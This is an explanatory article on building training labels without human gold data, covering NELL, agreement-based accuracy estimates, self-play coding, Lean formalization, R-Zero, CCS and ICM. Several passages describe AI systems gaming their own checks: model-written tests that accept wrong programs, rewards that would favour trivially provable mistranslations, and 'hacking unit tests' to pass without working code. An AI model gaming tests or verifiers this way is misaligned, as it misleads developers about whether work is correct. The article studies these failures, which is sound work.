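Precision on this test eventually rose again, reaching 85% in November 2014. NELL then held about 89 million entries, but only 2 million with high confidence. Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues (2018) report in *Never-Ending Learning*, an expanded version of the earlier paper, that these totals had grown to 117 million and 3.81 million by July 2017. The 85% covers only the most confident predictions, so it can't be compared directly with the 74% for everything NELL accepted in 2010.

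### How browser cookies became baked goods

One of NELL's best-documented errors began when it correctly listed "cookies" as a baked good. Many web pages use the word for small files that websites store in a browser, and from text about these files, NELL learned that the phrase "are enabled in" follows baked goods.

The phrase led NELL to "persistent cookies," a type of browser file. The method based on the form of a name also gave this candidate a high probability, because it ended in "cookies." Since both methods supported the candidate, NELL promoted "persistent cookies" to its list of baked goods.

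Tom Mitchell, who worked on NELL, told the New York Times about a similar case. NELL had classified "Internet cookies" as a baked good and had read the sentence "I deleted my Internet cookies." When it then read "I deleted my files," it concluded that files were probably baked goods too. "It started this whole avalanche of mistakes," Mitchell said. He corrected the cookies entry and restarted NELL's learning of the category.

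Mutual exclusion could have stopped NELL from classifying "persistent cookies" as a baked good only if NELL had already linked the phrase to a category that excluded baked goods. The article suggests that NELL's database lacked that knowledge. The type constraint didn't apply either, because the claim put something in a category rather than stating a relation between two things.

Once in the list, the error could also make later type checks less useful. NELL eventually added a relation between baked goods and the beverages people serve with them. A claim that people serve persistent cookies with tea would satisfy the relation's type constraint, because NELL's list includes persistent cookies as a baked good.

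Requiring two methods to agree did not help, because the same word misled both and their errors were not independent.

NELL could make this kind of mistake with phrases alone. It gave a candidate supported by c phrases the probability

1 − 0.5<sup>c</sup>

so each additional phrase halved the estimated chance of error. Four phrases give a probability of about 94%, which is above the 90% needed for promotion without a second method. But if NELL learned all four from text about browser cookies, they repeat one misunderstanding and shouldn't count as four pieces of evidence.

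NELL made a similar error with sports positions. After collecting correct examples such as "quarterback" and "first base," it began classifying phrases ending in "layer" as positions, including "cloud layer." Mitchell and colleagues call this a systematic error and say that NELL had no easy way to detect that most such phrases are unrelated to sport.

### What the ontology leaves out or gets wrong

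A missing category can leave a class of errors undetected. NELL's precision was below 50% for authors in machine learning, and many of the mistakes were computer scientists in other fields, such as Robert Kraut, who studies human–computer interaction. Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding a category for authors in that field to provide counterexamples. Making the two categories mutually exclusive would help with researchers like Kraut, but it would also reject correct entries, because some people publish in both fields.

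A type can also be too broad. One relation was supposed to connect a product with the kind of product it is, but the ontology allowed any "item" in the second position, so NELL accepted "PC" as the kind of product that Microsoft Office is. Precision for this relation stayed between 20% and 44% throughout the 67-day run, and the researchers thought a narrower type might have improved it.

Even when the types are correct, a type constraint may rule out few errors. NELL also stayed below 50% on the capitals of countries, where the constraint accepts any city paired with any country.

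Other constraints reject facts that are true. *Toward a new instances of NELL* (Duarte and Maret, 2016) explains that people setting up the ontology for a new language list each category's exceptions to mutual exclusion. For instance, a politician can also be a professor, an astronaut or a celebrity. If they forget an exception, the system treats two compatible categories as exclusive. The 2009 prototype used politicians as counterexamples for athletes, which would count against classifying George Weah, a footballer who became president of Liberia, as an athlete.

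Duarte and Maret's ontology also limits each company to one chief executive and each chief executive to one company. At the time, Jack Dorsey was running both Twitter and Square, so a program that strictly enforced the second limit would have rejected one of these facts.

The order in which NELL found its facts also mattered. The 2010 version never removed an entry after accepting it, and it rejected any later entry that put the same name in a conflicting category. If the wrong entry came first, mutual exclusion kept the right one out.

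Words with two meanings caused the same problem, because the early system stored words rather than the things they refer to. If it had treated food and companies as mutually exclusive, it could have listed "apple" under only one. The researchers later separated words from their meanings, allowed NELL to delete entries, and turned most constraints into penalties that strong evidence could outweigh. Using penalties makes NELL more likely to accept unusual true facts, but it also lets through false entries when several methods make the same mistake.

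### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Mitchell and colleagues designed NELL to become more consistent over time, but they consider it an open theoretical question under what conditions greater consistency also brings greater correctness.

In 2014, Emmanouil Platanios, Avrim Blum and Mitchell showed that agreement among three or more methods can reveal how accurate each one is without gold labels, if the methods do better than chance and make independent errors.

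For yes-or-no labels, the calculation is short. Suppose two methods have accuracies p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement, a<sub>12</sub>, satisfies

2a<sub>12</sub> − 1 = (2p<sub>1</sub> − 1)(2p<sub>2</sub> − 1)

Three methods give three such equations, one for each pair, and three unknown accuracies. Solving for p<sub>1</sub> gives

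(2p<sub>1</sub> − 1)² = (2a<sub>12</sub> − 1)(2a<sub>13</sub> − 1) / (2a<sub>23</sub> − 1)

If the three methods are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the first and second agree on 74% of cases, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Putting these agreement rates into the formula correctly gives p<sub>1</sub> = 90%.

Shared errors make the accuracy estimates too high. Suppose the methods that are 90% and 80% accurate are both wrong on 5% of cases, instead of the 2% expected if their errors were independent. Their agreement rises from 74% to 80%, although neither has become more accurate. The formula now gives accuracies of 95% and 84%.

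The errors of NELL's methods were not fully independent, as the cookies example showed. Platanios and colleagues therefore assumed only that weaker dependence between errors is more likely than stronger dependence. For 15 of NELL's categories, their accuracy estimates differed from the true accuracies by less than one percentage point on average. A developer could use such estimates to find the categories that most need human attention, but would still have to check individual entries to find the wrong ones.

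## Self-play: type checkers, execution and tests written by the same model

NELL could reject the claim that Boston is a chief executive because a city is not a person, but it had little except more web pages to check its facts against. Programs written by a language model can be checked better, because a computer can run them and record what they return. Some self-play systems use these results as labels.

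### How Absolute Zero makes its own tasks

*Absolute Zero* uses one language model as both a proposer, which writes tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. Each task consists of a program, an input and the output the program returns for that input.

The proposer reads a few earlier tasks and writes a new Python program and an input for it. A Python interpreter then runs the program on that input. The task is valid if the program returns a result without an error, uses no package listed as risky, and returns the same result on a second run. That result becomes the gold label because it comes from running the program rather than from the model's prediction.

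The system then hides one part of the task, which the solver tries to supply. The solver may have to predict the output, or find an input that produces a given output. For example, if the program squares a number and the output is 9, both 3 and −3 are correct. In a third version, the solver sees half of a program's input-output pairs and a short description, and has to write a program that also works on the other half.

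The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer gets 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate over several attempts, so it gets 0.75 for a task that the solver solves a quarter of the time. It gets nothing for tasks that the solver always or never solves. These rewards steer the proposer towards tasks that are hard but possible.

Both rewards depend on running code. The proposer's reward also depends on the model's own performance, but running each attempt in Python determines whether it is correct, so the model gains nothing by agreeing with itself. Only the description in the third version is unchecked, and Zhao and colleagues place no constraints on it. A bad description could mislead the solver, but it couldn't make a wrong program pass on the hidden inputs.

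The loop started with a single program that returned its input unchanged. This training raised a small coding model's average on coding and maths benchmarks from 40.2% to 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on tasks collected by people.

Execution provides such reliable labels here because the only question is what a program returns, and the program has no intended behavior to violate. When a person describes a task in words, running the program is not enough to determine whether it is correct.

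### A misreading that passes every check

Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts exam scores in descending order. The model misreads this as lowest first and writes a program that sorts that way. It then writes a test based on the same misreading, which checks that the program returns 1, 2, 3 for the scores 3, 1, 2.

The table shows how five possible programs would do on three checks, from the weakest to the strongest.

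| What the program does | Parses and returns a list of numbers | Gives the same result twice | Passes the model's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the word "sorted" | No | Yes | No |
| Shuffles the scores | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |
| Returns the scores unchanged | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sorts from lowest to highest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sorts from highest to lowest | Yes | Yes | No |

The type check rules out only the program that returns a word. Running each program twice exposes most random behaviour, though two shuffles of three different scores give the same order one time in six. Neither check depends on which order the user wanted. The test does depend on it, but it contains the misreading, so it accepts the wrong program and rejects the only correct one.

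If a developer used this test as a training signal, the model would learn to repeat its mistake. More tests based on the same misreading wouldn't help.

Suppose the model misreads 10% of requests in this way. If it bases the tests on its program, the program and the tests will share the misreading on all of those requests. If it instead rereads the request before writing the tests, and the second reading is independent of the first, the program and the tests will share the misreading on only 1% of requests. When the same model does the rereading, the rate will usually fall between 1% and 10%, because whatever misled it the first time may mislead it again.

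### How often model-written tests are wrong

*On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that when a model wrote its tests after writing faulty code, fault detection was only 14%, significantly lower than when it wrote the tests independently.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, asked 11 models to write tests for 318 Java methods that had contained real bugs. One method was supposed to return "true" for two pieces of text with the same characters, even if the program stored them in different formats. The buggy version returned "false" for such a pair, and a model that saw this code wrote a test that expected "false."

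The researchers call a test *misguided* if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the corrected one. Models wrote significantly more misguided tests when shown the buggy code than when shown the corrected code, and fewer tests that found the bug. But most of the tests that passed on the buggy code also passed on the corrected code. These tests were correct but didn't include an input that triggered the bug.

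Hiding the code from the model while it wrote tests led to fewer misguided tests and more bugs found. In the researchers' method, the model first describes what the code is meant to do, then writes tests from the description alone. Adding the description but leaving the buggy code in view did not help much. The description can still reproduce the bug, since the model has to infer the purpose from the faulty code. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) similarly concludes that writing a correct specification still needs a human.

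Tests that a model writes itself can also make its programs look better than they are. *Coding Triangle* (2025) found that programs passed the model's own tests at rates up to 40% higher than they passed gold tests. When the model's tests used random inputs and a correct program supplied the expected outputs, the difference was at most 5%, which suggests that wrong expected outputs caused much of the gap. The model could fail a problem completely and still pass all of its own tests, but those tests did catch some of its errors.

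Wrong tests also reject correct programs. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, measured the accuracy of tests written by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. About 73% were correct on a set of simple problems and 21% on a set of competition problems, so about four in five of the competition tests would have failed a correct program.

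*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined 100 invalid tests to find out what had gone wrong. In 28, the model expected behaviour that the description didn't ask for, in 19 it called the wrong function, and in 15 it misunderstood the description. The paper proposes comparing tests with programs that the model wrote separately, and discarding tests that conflict with them. This should work well for invented requirements, because a separately written program is unlikely to contain the same ones, but it would miss a misunderstanding that appears in both the test and the programs.

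### Training the coder and the tester together

Wang and colleagues trained a single model to write both programs and tests. For each problem, it wrote 16 of each, and the system ran every program on every test. The system counted a program as correct if it passed all the gold tests that came with the problem.

Programs earned a reward for each gold test they passed. A model-written test that accepted every correct program earned a point for each wrong program it rejected. A test that rejected a correct program lost a point for each wrong program it accepted.

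Without points for rejecting wrong programs, the model could earn full reward by writing tests that accept everything. When the researchers rewarded tests only for accepting correct programs, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests and 14.7% of the wrong ones. When they also rewarded tests for rejecting wrong programs, these figures fell to 36.5% and 9.1%.

Across five benchmarks and two model sizes, training raised the accuracy of tests by an average of 37.8 percentage points and the accuracy of programs by 5.3 points. When the model wrote 16 programs and picked the one that passed the most of its own tests, accuracy rose by 9 points.

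Wang and colleagues also worked out when this way of picking a program is reliable. Let p be the share of tests that are correct, a the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b the chance that it passes a wrong test. A correct program passes every correct test and no wrong ones. Its average lead over a wrong program, per test, is

μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

If μ is positive, a correct program will almost certainly score higher than a wrong one, given enough tests. With a at 36.5% and b at 9.1%, μ is positive as long as more than about 13% of the tests are correct. Wrong tests do little harm if wrong programs rarely make the exact mistakes those tests expect.

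The sorting example is the opposite case. Every test is wrong, so p is 0, and the wrong program passes all of them, so b is 1. This makes μ equal to −1, and every additional test increases the wrong program's lead.

The researchers then trained another model with rewards from a trained tester instead of gold tests. That model improved about as much as it did with gold tests. This is strong evidence that model-written tests can be a useful training signal on average, though the coder and tester could both misread some requests without the average showing it.

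### Translating mathematics into Lean

Mathematicians can avoid relying on tests by writing a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms. But Lean checks only the proof of the formal statement, and a model that translates a problem into Lean may change the problem's meaning.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A plausible translation into Lean replaces "positive whole numbers" with "natural numbers." Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the translated statement is false. It still compiles, because compiling a statement checks little more than whether its parts have the right types.

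No one can prove that version, so someone would eventually notice the mistake. A mistranslation that is easy to prove is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) starts with a theorem that a continuous function on certain sets reaches a maximum value. The correct translation states that *some point x has a value at least as high as every point y*. Swapping the order gives *for every point y, some point x has a value at least as high*, which is trivially true because x can be y. Lean would accept both this statement and its one-line proof, and a system that rewarded a model for proving its own translations would favour the mistranslation.

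*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often translations compile without being faithful. The study used 227 statements from university textbooks and accepted a translation if it compiled and two judge models each gave it at least 9 out of 10. A human expert confirmed 67 of the 70 accepted translations in one sample.

| System | Compiled | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
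| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages from Lean | 89.4% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages, search and a drafting model | 87.2% | 57.7% |

Error messages made the model much better at translation but improved compilation even more, so the share of compiling statements that the judges accepted fell from 83% to 63%. The model revised its statements until they compiled, and some revisions changed the meaning. For the system with all the tools, the judges rejected 67 compiling translations, and most human reviewers agreed that 54 of them were wrong.

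One rejected statement was that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. In the textbook version, every matrix in the set has an inverse. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, assigns the zero matrix as the "inverse" of any matrix that doesn't have one. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity. One of the judge models and one of the three human reviewers gave this translation 10 out of 10.

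Newer models make far fewer such errors. In a single attempt, 94.3% of GPT-6 Astra's translations compiled, as did 96.0% of Claude Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83.3% for each model. Two other models reviewed the 54 rejections and attributed only 4 to translation errors and most of the rest to mistakes by the judge. However, one reviewer was Claude Opus 5.5, whose translations were being tested, and nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, so the true error rate could be higher.

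This also shows how a judge can become less useful as the model it judges improves. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of translations are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are right, but if only 1% are unfaithful, just 8% of its rejections are right. A developer who trained the better model on those verdicts would mostly be penalising faithful translations.

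### Translating back again

Another check is to have a model translate the Lean statement back into English and compare the result with the original. If the first translation changed "odd" to "prime," an accurate translation back would reveal the change. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives this substitution as an example of an error that Lean itself would accept.

The round trip can miss an error in three ways. When translating back from Lean, the model may recognise a famous theorem and write the usual version instead of what the code states. *FaithformBench* (2026) describes a similar problem when translating into Lean, called *silent correction*, where a model turns a false statement into a true one. The same misunderstanding can affect both translations. A model that thinks "descending" means lowest first would translate it into Lean as ascending order, then translate that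 back as "descending."

The third problem arises even when the translation back is accurate word for word. The translated matrix statement would still read "a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity," because the error is in how Mathlib defines an inverse. The translation of the false version of Fermat's theorem would use the term "natural numbers," which many readers take to start at 1.

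Developers can instead compare two Lean translations of the same statement by having a program prove each from the other. Each proof has to use the statement it starts from, because any two provable theorems would otherwise count as equivalent. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of accepted translations, and the program proved 113 equivalent but couldn't settle the other 70. Two translations proved equivalent may still contain the same mistake.

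### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A short statement that experts have inspected removes most of this uncertainty. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. The proof, found with Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean.

Nobody had to read those lines to know that the proof was correct. More than a year earlier, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work on Mathlib. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined the statement carefully, and Loeffler and Stoll had no proof to fit it to when they wrote it.

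*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes the remaining checks. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers by different developers accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also shows that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge had not added an extra assumption.

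A short theorem statement can still be hard to check if it depends on long definitions. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. According to the Xena blog, the definitions that give the statement its meaning take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-written library, and its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system managed to prove the theorem. Many mistakes in the definitions would make the theorem false, but the proof is still weaker evidence than inspection.

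Sometimes the formal theorem is not the one the paper advertises. OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code in October 2026, and Xena found that in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a developer who treated "has a Lean proof" as a gold label for the paper would have been wrong about those cases.

### Loops with no program to check the answer

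Many questions can't be checked by running a program or proving a formal statement. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a self-play system for maths questions in ordinary language. It starts with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them.

The Solver answers each question ten times to produce a majority-vote label. It then trains on these questions and earns a reward whenever its answer matches the label. The Challenger's reward is

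1 − 2|v − ½|

where v is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one. A question earns the full reward if five answers match, 0.4 if eight do and nothing if all ten do. Apart from a check on the question's format and a penalty for repetition, both rewards come from the Solver's agreement with itself.

The Challenger therefore learns to write questions that divide the Solver, where the most common answer is least reliable. The system drops any question on which more than seven answers match, which removes many of the safest labels. It also drops those with fewer than three matches, since they are often ambiguous or impossible to answer. Absolute Zero also rewards its proposer for hard tasks, but Python computes the labels, so harder tasks don't make them less accurate.

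To measure label accuracy, Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each round and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the pseudo-labels | 79% | 69% | 63% |
| Accuracy of the round 1 Solver on these questions | 59% | 53% | 47% |

The round 1 Solver did worse on each new set, so the questions were getting harder. The Solver also improved. By round 3 it answered 50.5% of the hardest set correctly, compared with 44% for the original model.

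Labels that are wrong a third of the time can evidently still improve a model for a while. When a 4-billion-parameter model trained on these labels, its average maths score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. A 0.6-billion-parameter model's score peaked after the first round. With an 8-billion-parameter model, R-Zero scored slightly higher on maths than Absolute Zero, at 53.7 against 52.7, although Absolute Zero trained on code and R-Zero on maths questions.

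Later systems vary in how long the gains last. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models to reason about images without outside data, reports that average accuracy was still rising in the fifth round. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but gives the Challenger some human-written examples and mixes human tasks into the training questions.

*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* replaces the vote with a calculation. A model describes an image as a list of separate claims, such as the colour of a mug and its position next to a book, and a visual checker tests each claim. Programs then generate questions from the description and compute the answers. The answers always follow from the description, but if the model describes a red mug as blue and the checker misses the mistake, the label will also be "blue".

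## Choosing true/false labels by negation and mutual exclusion

When no program can compute the answers, a developer can still search for the set of labels that fits together best. Two methods do this for true/false labels. Contrast-Consistent Search uses the rule that a claim and its negation have opposite truth values. Internal Coherence Maximization uses similar rules but also requires that the model can predict each label from the others.

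### Contrast-Consistent Search

A model that has learned to imitate people may repeat a common misconception even if it has the information to recognise the error. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore examines a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text, rather than its answers. The paper's method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), looks for a pattern in these numbers that separates true statements from false ones, without training on statements already labelled true or false.

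CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No." It runs the model on both and records the activations at the end of each. The two sets of activations differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No," and partly because one is true and the other false. CCS removes the first difference by subtracting the average activations of the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and doing the same for the "No" texts.

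A *probe*, a small classifier, then converts the activations for each text into a probability that the text is true. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Training changes the probe but not the language model. If the probe gives the two texts the probabilities p<sub>yes</sub> and p<sub>no</sub>, its *loss*, the quantity that training tries to minimise, is

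(p<sub>yes</sub> + p<sub>no</sub> − 1)² + min(p<sub>yes</sub>, p<sub>no</sub>)²

averaged over all the questions. The first part is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every text a probability of 0.5, which is a degenerate labelling. The second part, the confidence term, discourages this because it is small only if at least one of the probabilities is close to 0. On its own, it would let the probe give 0 to both texts.

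| p<sub>yes</sub> | p<sub>no</sub> | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The CCS loss is the same whether the probe gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, or the reverse. Swapping true and false for every question therefore leaves the total loss unchanged. CCS can sort answers into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and reported the higher accuracy, which requires some gold labels, but only enough to choose between the two options.

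They also suggested using combined claims to identify which group is false. Suppose CCS puts "cats are mammals" and "spiders are insects" in different groups. One of the two claims must be false, so the combined claim "cats are mammals and spiders are insects" is also false, and the group that contains it is the false one. This works only if the model's activations also reflect the truth of combined claims.

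Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for their tendency to favour one answer. A probe trained on gold labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained much information that CCS did not find.

In another test, the researchers put absurd answers before each question, such as a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This cut the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seems to have found knowledge that the model's answers no longer reflected. Putting correct answers before the question had a similar effect on the model, so the unusual prompt may have confused the model rather than led it to imitate falsehoods.

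The consistency term contributed little to these results. Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most and does not require probabilities to add up to 1. It reached 70.1%, about one percentage point less than CCS. Most of the performance seems to come from pairing each answer with its opposite.

### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the loss

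Burns and colleagues expected CCS to find truth because they thought few other features in a language model would be consistent in the same way. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the CCS loss cannot distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no feature of the questions.

Suppose "Yes" gets a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 for every question with an even number of words, and the reverse for the rest. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value. The same construction works for any way of dividing the questions into two groups. For 1,000 questions, 2<sup>1000</sup> sets of answers have zero loss, and only one is entirely right.

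A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Swapping true and false on any subset of the questions doesn't change the loss, so any probe's answers can become any other set of answers at the same loss. The theorem uses a corrected confidence term because the original changes after a swap when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. For example, the original loss is 0.05 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, but 0.02 after the swap to 0.1 and 0.8.

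The theorems don't show that CCS will find a useless feature. A simple probe can't express most of the 2<sup>1000</sup> sets of answers, and training may favour some of the sets it can express. But CCS's success then depends on which features are most prominent in the activations, and logic doesn't guarantee that truth is among them. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) similarly notes that every yes-or-no variable should show this kind of consistency.

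Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS on film reviews using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to classify each review as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. CCS usually classified the reviews well without these words, but its accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, when they were added. Many of the probes had instead learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" and did so with 100% accuracy. Other probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, did not.

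Few real datasets contain anything like this, and extra constraints might rule out such an arbitrary feature. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that extra constraints would rule out another person's beliefs. Language models learn to predict what many different people would write, so their activations may represent the views of political groups, cultures or famous individuals. Someone who is wrong about many things can still be fairly logical about them, so labels that matched their beliefs would satisfy many of the same constraints as true labels. The combined claim about cats and spiders would expose a probe that had swapped true and false, but not one that had learned a consistent person's opinions.

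Burns suggested that there might be few enough truth-like features for a developer to list them all and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues think there would be too many for this. In one experiment, they added the opinion of a character called Alice to each prompt, and CCS learned to predict that opinion instead of the tone of the review. The probe could have detected only whether the opinion and the proposed answer used the same word, so this result may not show that the model represented Alice's beliefs.

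### Scoring labels by how well they predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the algorithm from Wen and colleagues, also starts without gold labels. It uses the probabilities a pretrained model gives to the words "True" and "False" rather than the model's activations. ICM's main addition is *mutual predictability*, which measures how confidently the model predicts each label given all the others.

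To calculate it, ICM removes one label from the set and puts the remaining examples and their labels in the model's prompt. It then records the probability the model gives to the missing label. It does this for each label in turn and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities:

P(D) = Σ<sub>i</sub> log p(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>, all the other labelled examples)

Here D is the set of labelled examples, x<sub>i</sub> is an example and y<sub>i</sub> is its label. The total is close to zero if the model assigns high probability to every label, and strongly negative if it assigns low probability to many of them. Labels should therefore score well if they all follow one concept that the model has learned, such as "the solution is correct."

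They can also score well for a bad reason. If every example in the prompt has the label "True," the model may confidently predict "True" for the next one as well. To prevent this, ICM subtracts a penalty for contradictions:

I(D) = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> c(x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>, y<sub>j</sub>)

where c is 1 if two labels contradict each other and 0 if they do not. The sum includes each pair in both orders, so one contradiction adds 2. The combined score is

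U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

where α sets how much predictability counts relative to consistency.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements about which of two actions is more harmless. One pair compares honesty with lying, and the other compares writing correct code with hacking unit tests, which means getting a program to pass its tests without making it work properly. The statements in each pair are opposites, so exactly one of them should be true. The table compares four of the 16 possible labellings.

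| Statement | Honesty and correct code | Lying and hacking | Honesty and hacking | Everything true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying is more harmless than honesty | False | True | False | True |
| Honesty is more harmless than lying | True | False | True | True |
| Hacking tests is more harmless than writing correct code | False | True | True | True |
| Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking tests | True | False | False | True |
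| Contradictory pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mutual predictability | High | Lower | Low | Can be high |

The consistency rule rejects only the last of these labellings. Choosing honesty and hacking is consistent, but it doesn't match any single idea of harmlessness, so the model should find the labels hard to predict. Choosing lying and hacking does match a single idea, harmfulness, which a person would apply after misreading "harmless" as "harmful." CCS cannot resolve this swap of true and false. ICM can, because the model has learned what "harmless" means and assigns a higher probability to honesty and correct code being the harmless options.

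If a model had learned that hacking tests was harmless, ICM could arrive at a wrong labelling that was both consistent and predictable.

### The search and the repair step

ICM can't score every possible labelling, because even 2,000 true/false labels have 2<sup>2000</sup> combinations. Instead it searches, starting with a few examples, typically eight, that it labels at random. Starting with no labels gave the model too little information about the task, while labelling the whole dataset at random often left the search stuck with bad labels.

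At each step, ICM picks another example, favouring those that share a constraint with one it has already labelled. It adds the label that the model considers more probable given the rest of the set and repairs any contradictions this creates. It then compares the new score with the old one and keeps the changes if the score has risen. If the score has changed by a negative amount Δ, ICM keeps them with probability

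e<sup>Δ/T</sup>

where T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls as the search continues. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of surviving the first step but only about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. Accepting some worse labels early on helps the search escape from a poor set, and becoming stricter later lets it settle. ICM can also return to an example and change its label.

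ICM needs the repair step because the penalty for contradictions is weak. With α at 50, the value Wen and colleagues start from, one contradiction lowers the score by 2 points, about as much as the score rises when the model's probability for a single label goes from 90% to 94%. They found that maximising the score alone still left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs contradictory pairs directly when doing so improves the score.

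ICM makes these repairs before deciding whether to keep the new label. Suppose it has marked a wrong answer to a maths problem as correct and then marks the right answer as correct too. If it calculated the score immediately, the contradiction would count against the new label. Repairing first lets ICM change the old label instead. This probably helps the method recover from a bad start. When Wen and colleagues deliberately made all the initial labels wrong on one task, final accuracy fell only moderately.

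### Accuracy compared with gold labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three main tasks. For GSM8K, the model judged whether a proposed solution to a school maths problem was correct. For TruthfulQA, it judged proposed answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. For Alpaca, it judged which of two responses to a user was more helpful and harmless. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 models on each set of labels and measured their accuracy on new examples, except for CCS, where they tested the probe directly.

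| Source of labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |
| Gold labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | – |
| Human annotators | – | – | 65.5% |
| Majority vote of ten GPT-4o labels | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| CCS probe | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% |

On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, training on labels from ICM was about one percentage point worse than training on gold labels. On Alpaca, it was 2.5 points better than training on human labels. The human labels came from one person per example, though, while the test used the majority view of four people. ICM may have helped by avoiding some of the random errors of individual annotators. The result doesn't show that ICM would beat more careful human labelling.

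The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post about the algorithm by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes the constraint as a ban on marking two different answers to the same question as correct. But *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experiments used a rule built from the gold labels, which required the model to give two answers the same label if their gold labels matched and different labels if they did not.

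This rule leaks information about the gold labels. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four have the same gold label, so the rule requires the model to mark them all true or all false. If the model correctly marks Rome false because it is a capital, it also gets the other three right, even if it has no information about them. The model may also give the all-false option a higher probability because four different cities can't all be the biggest. A developer would also need the gold labels to build this rule.

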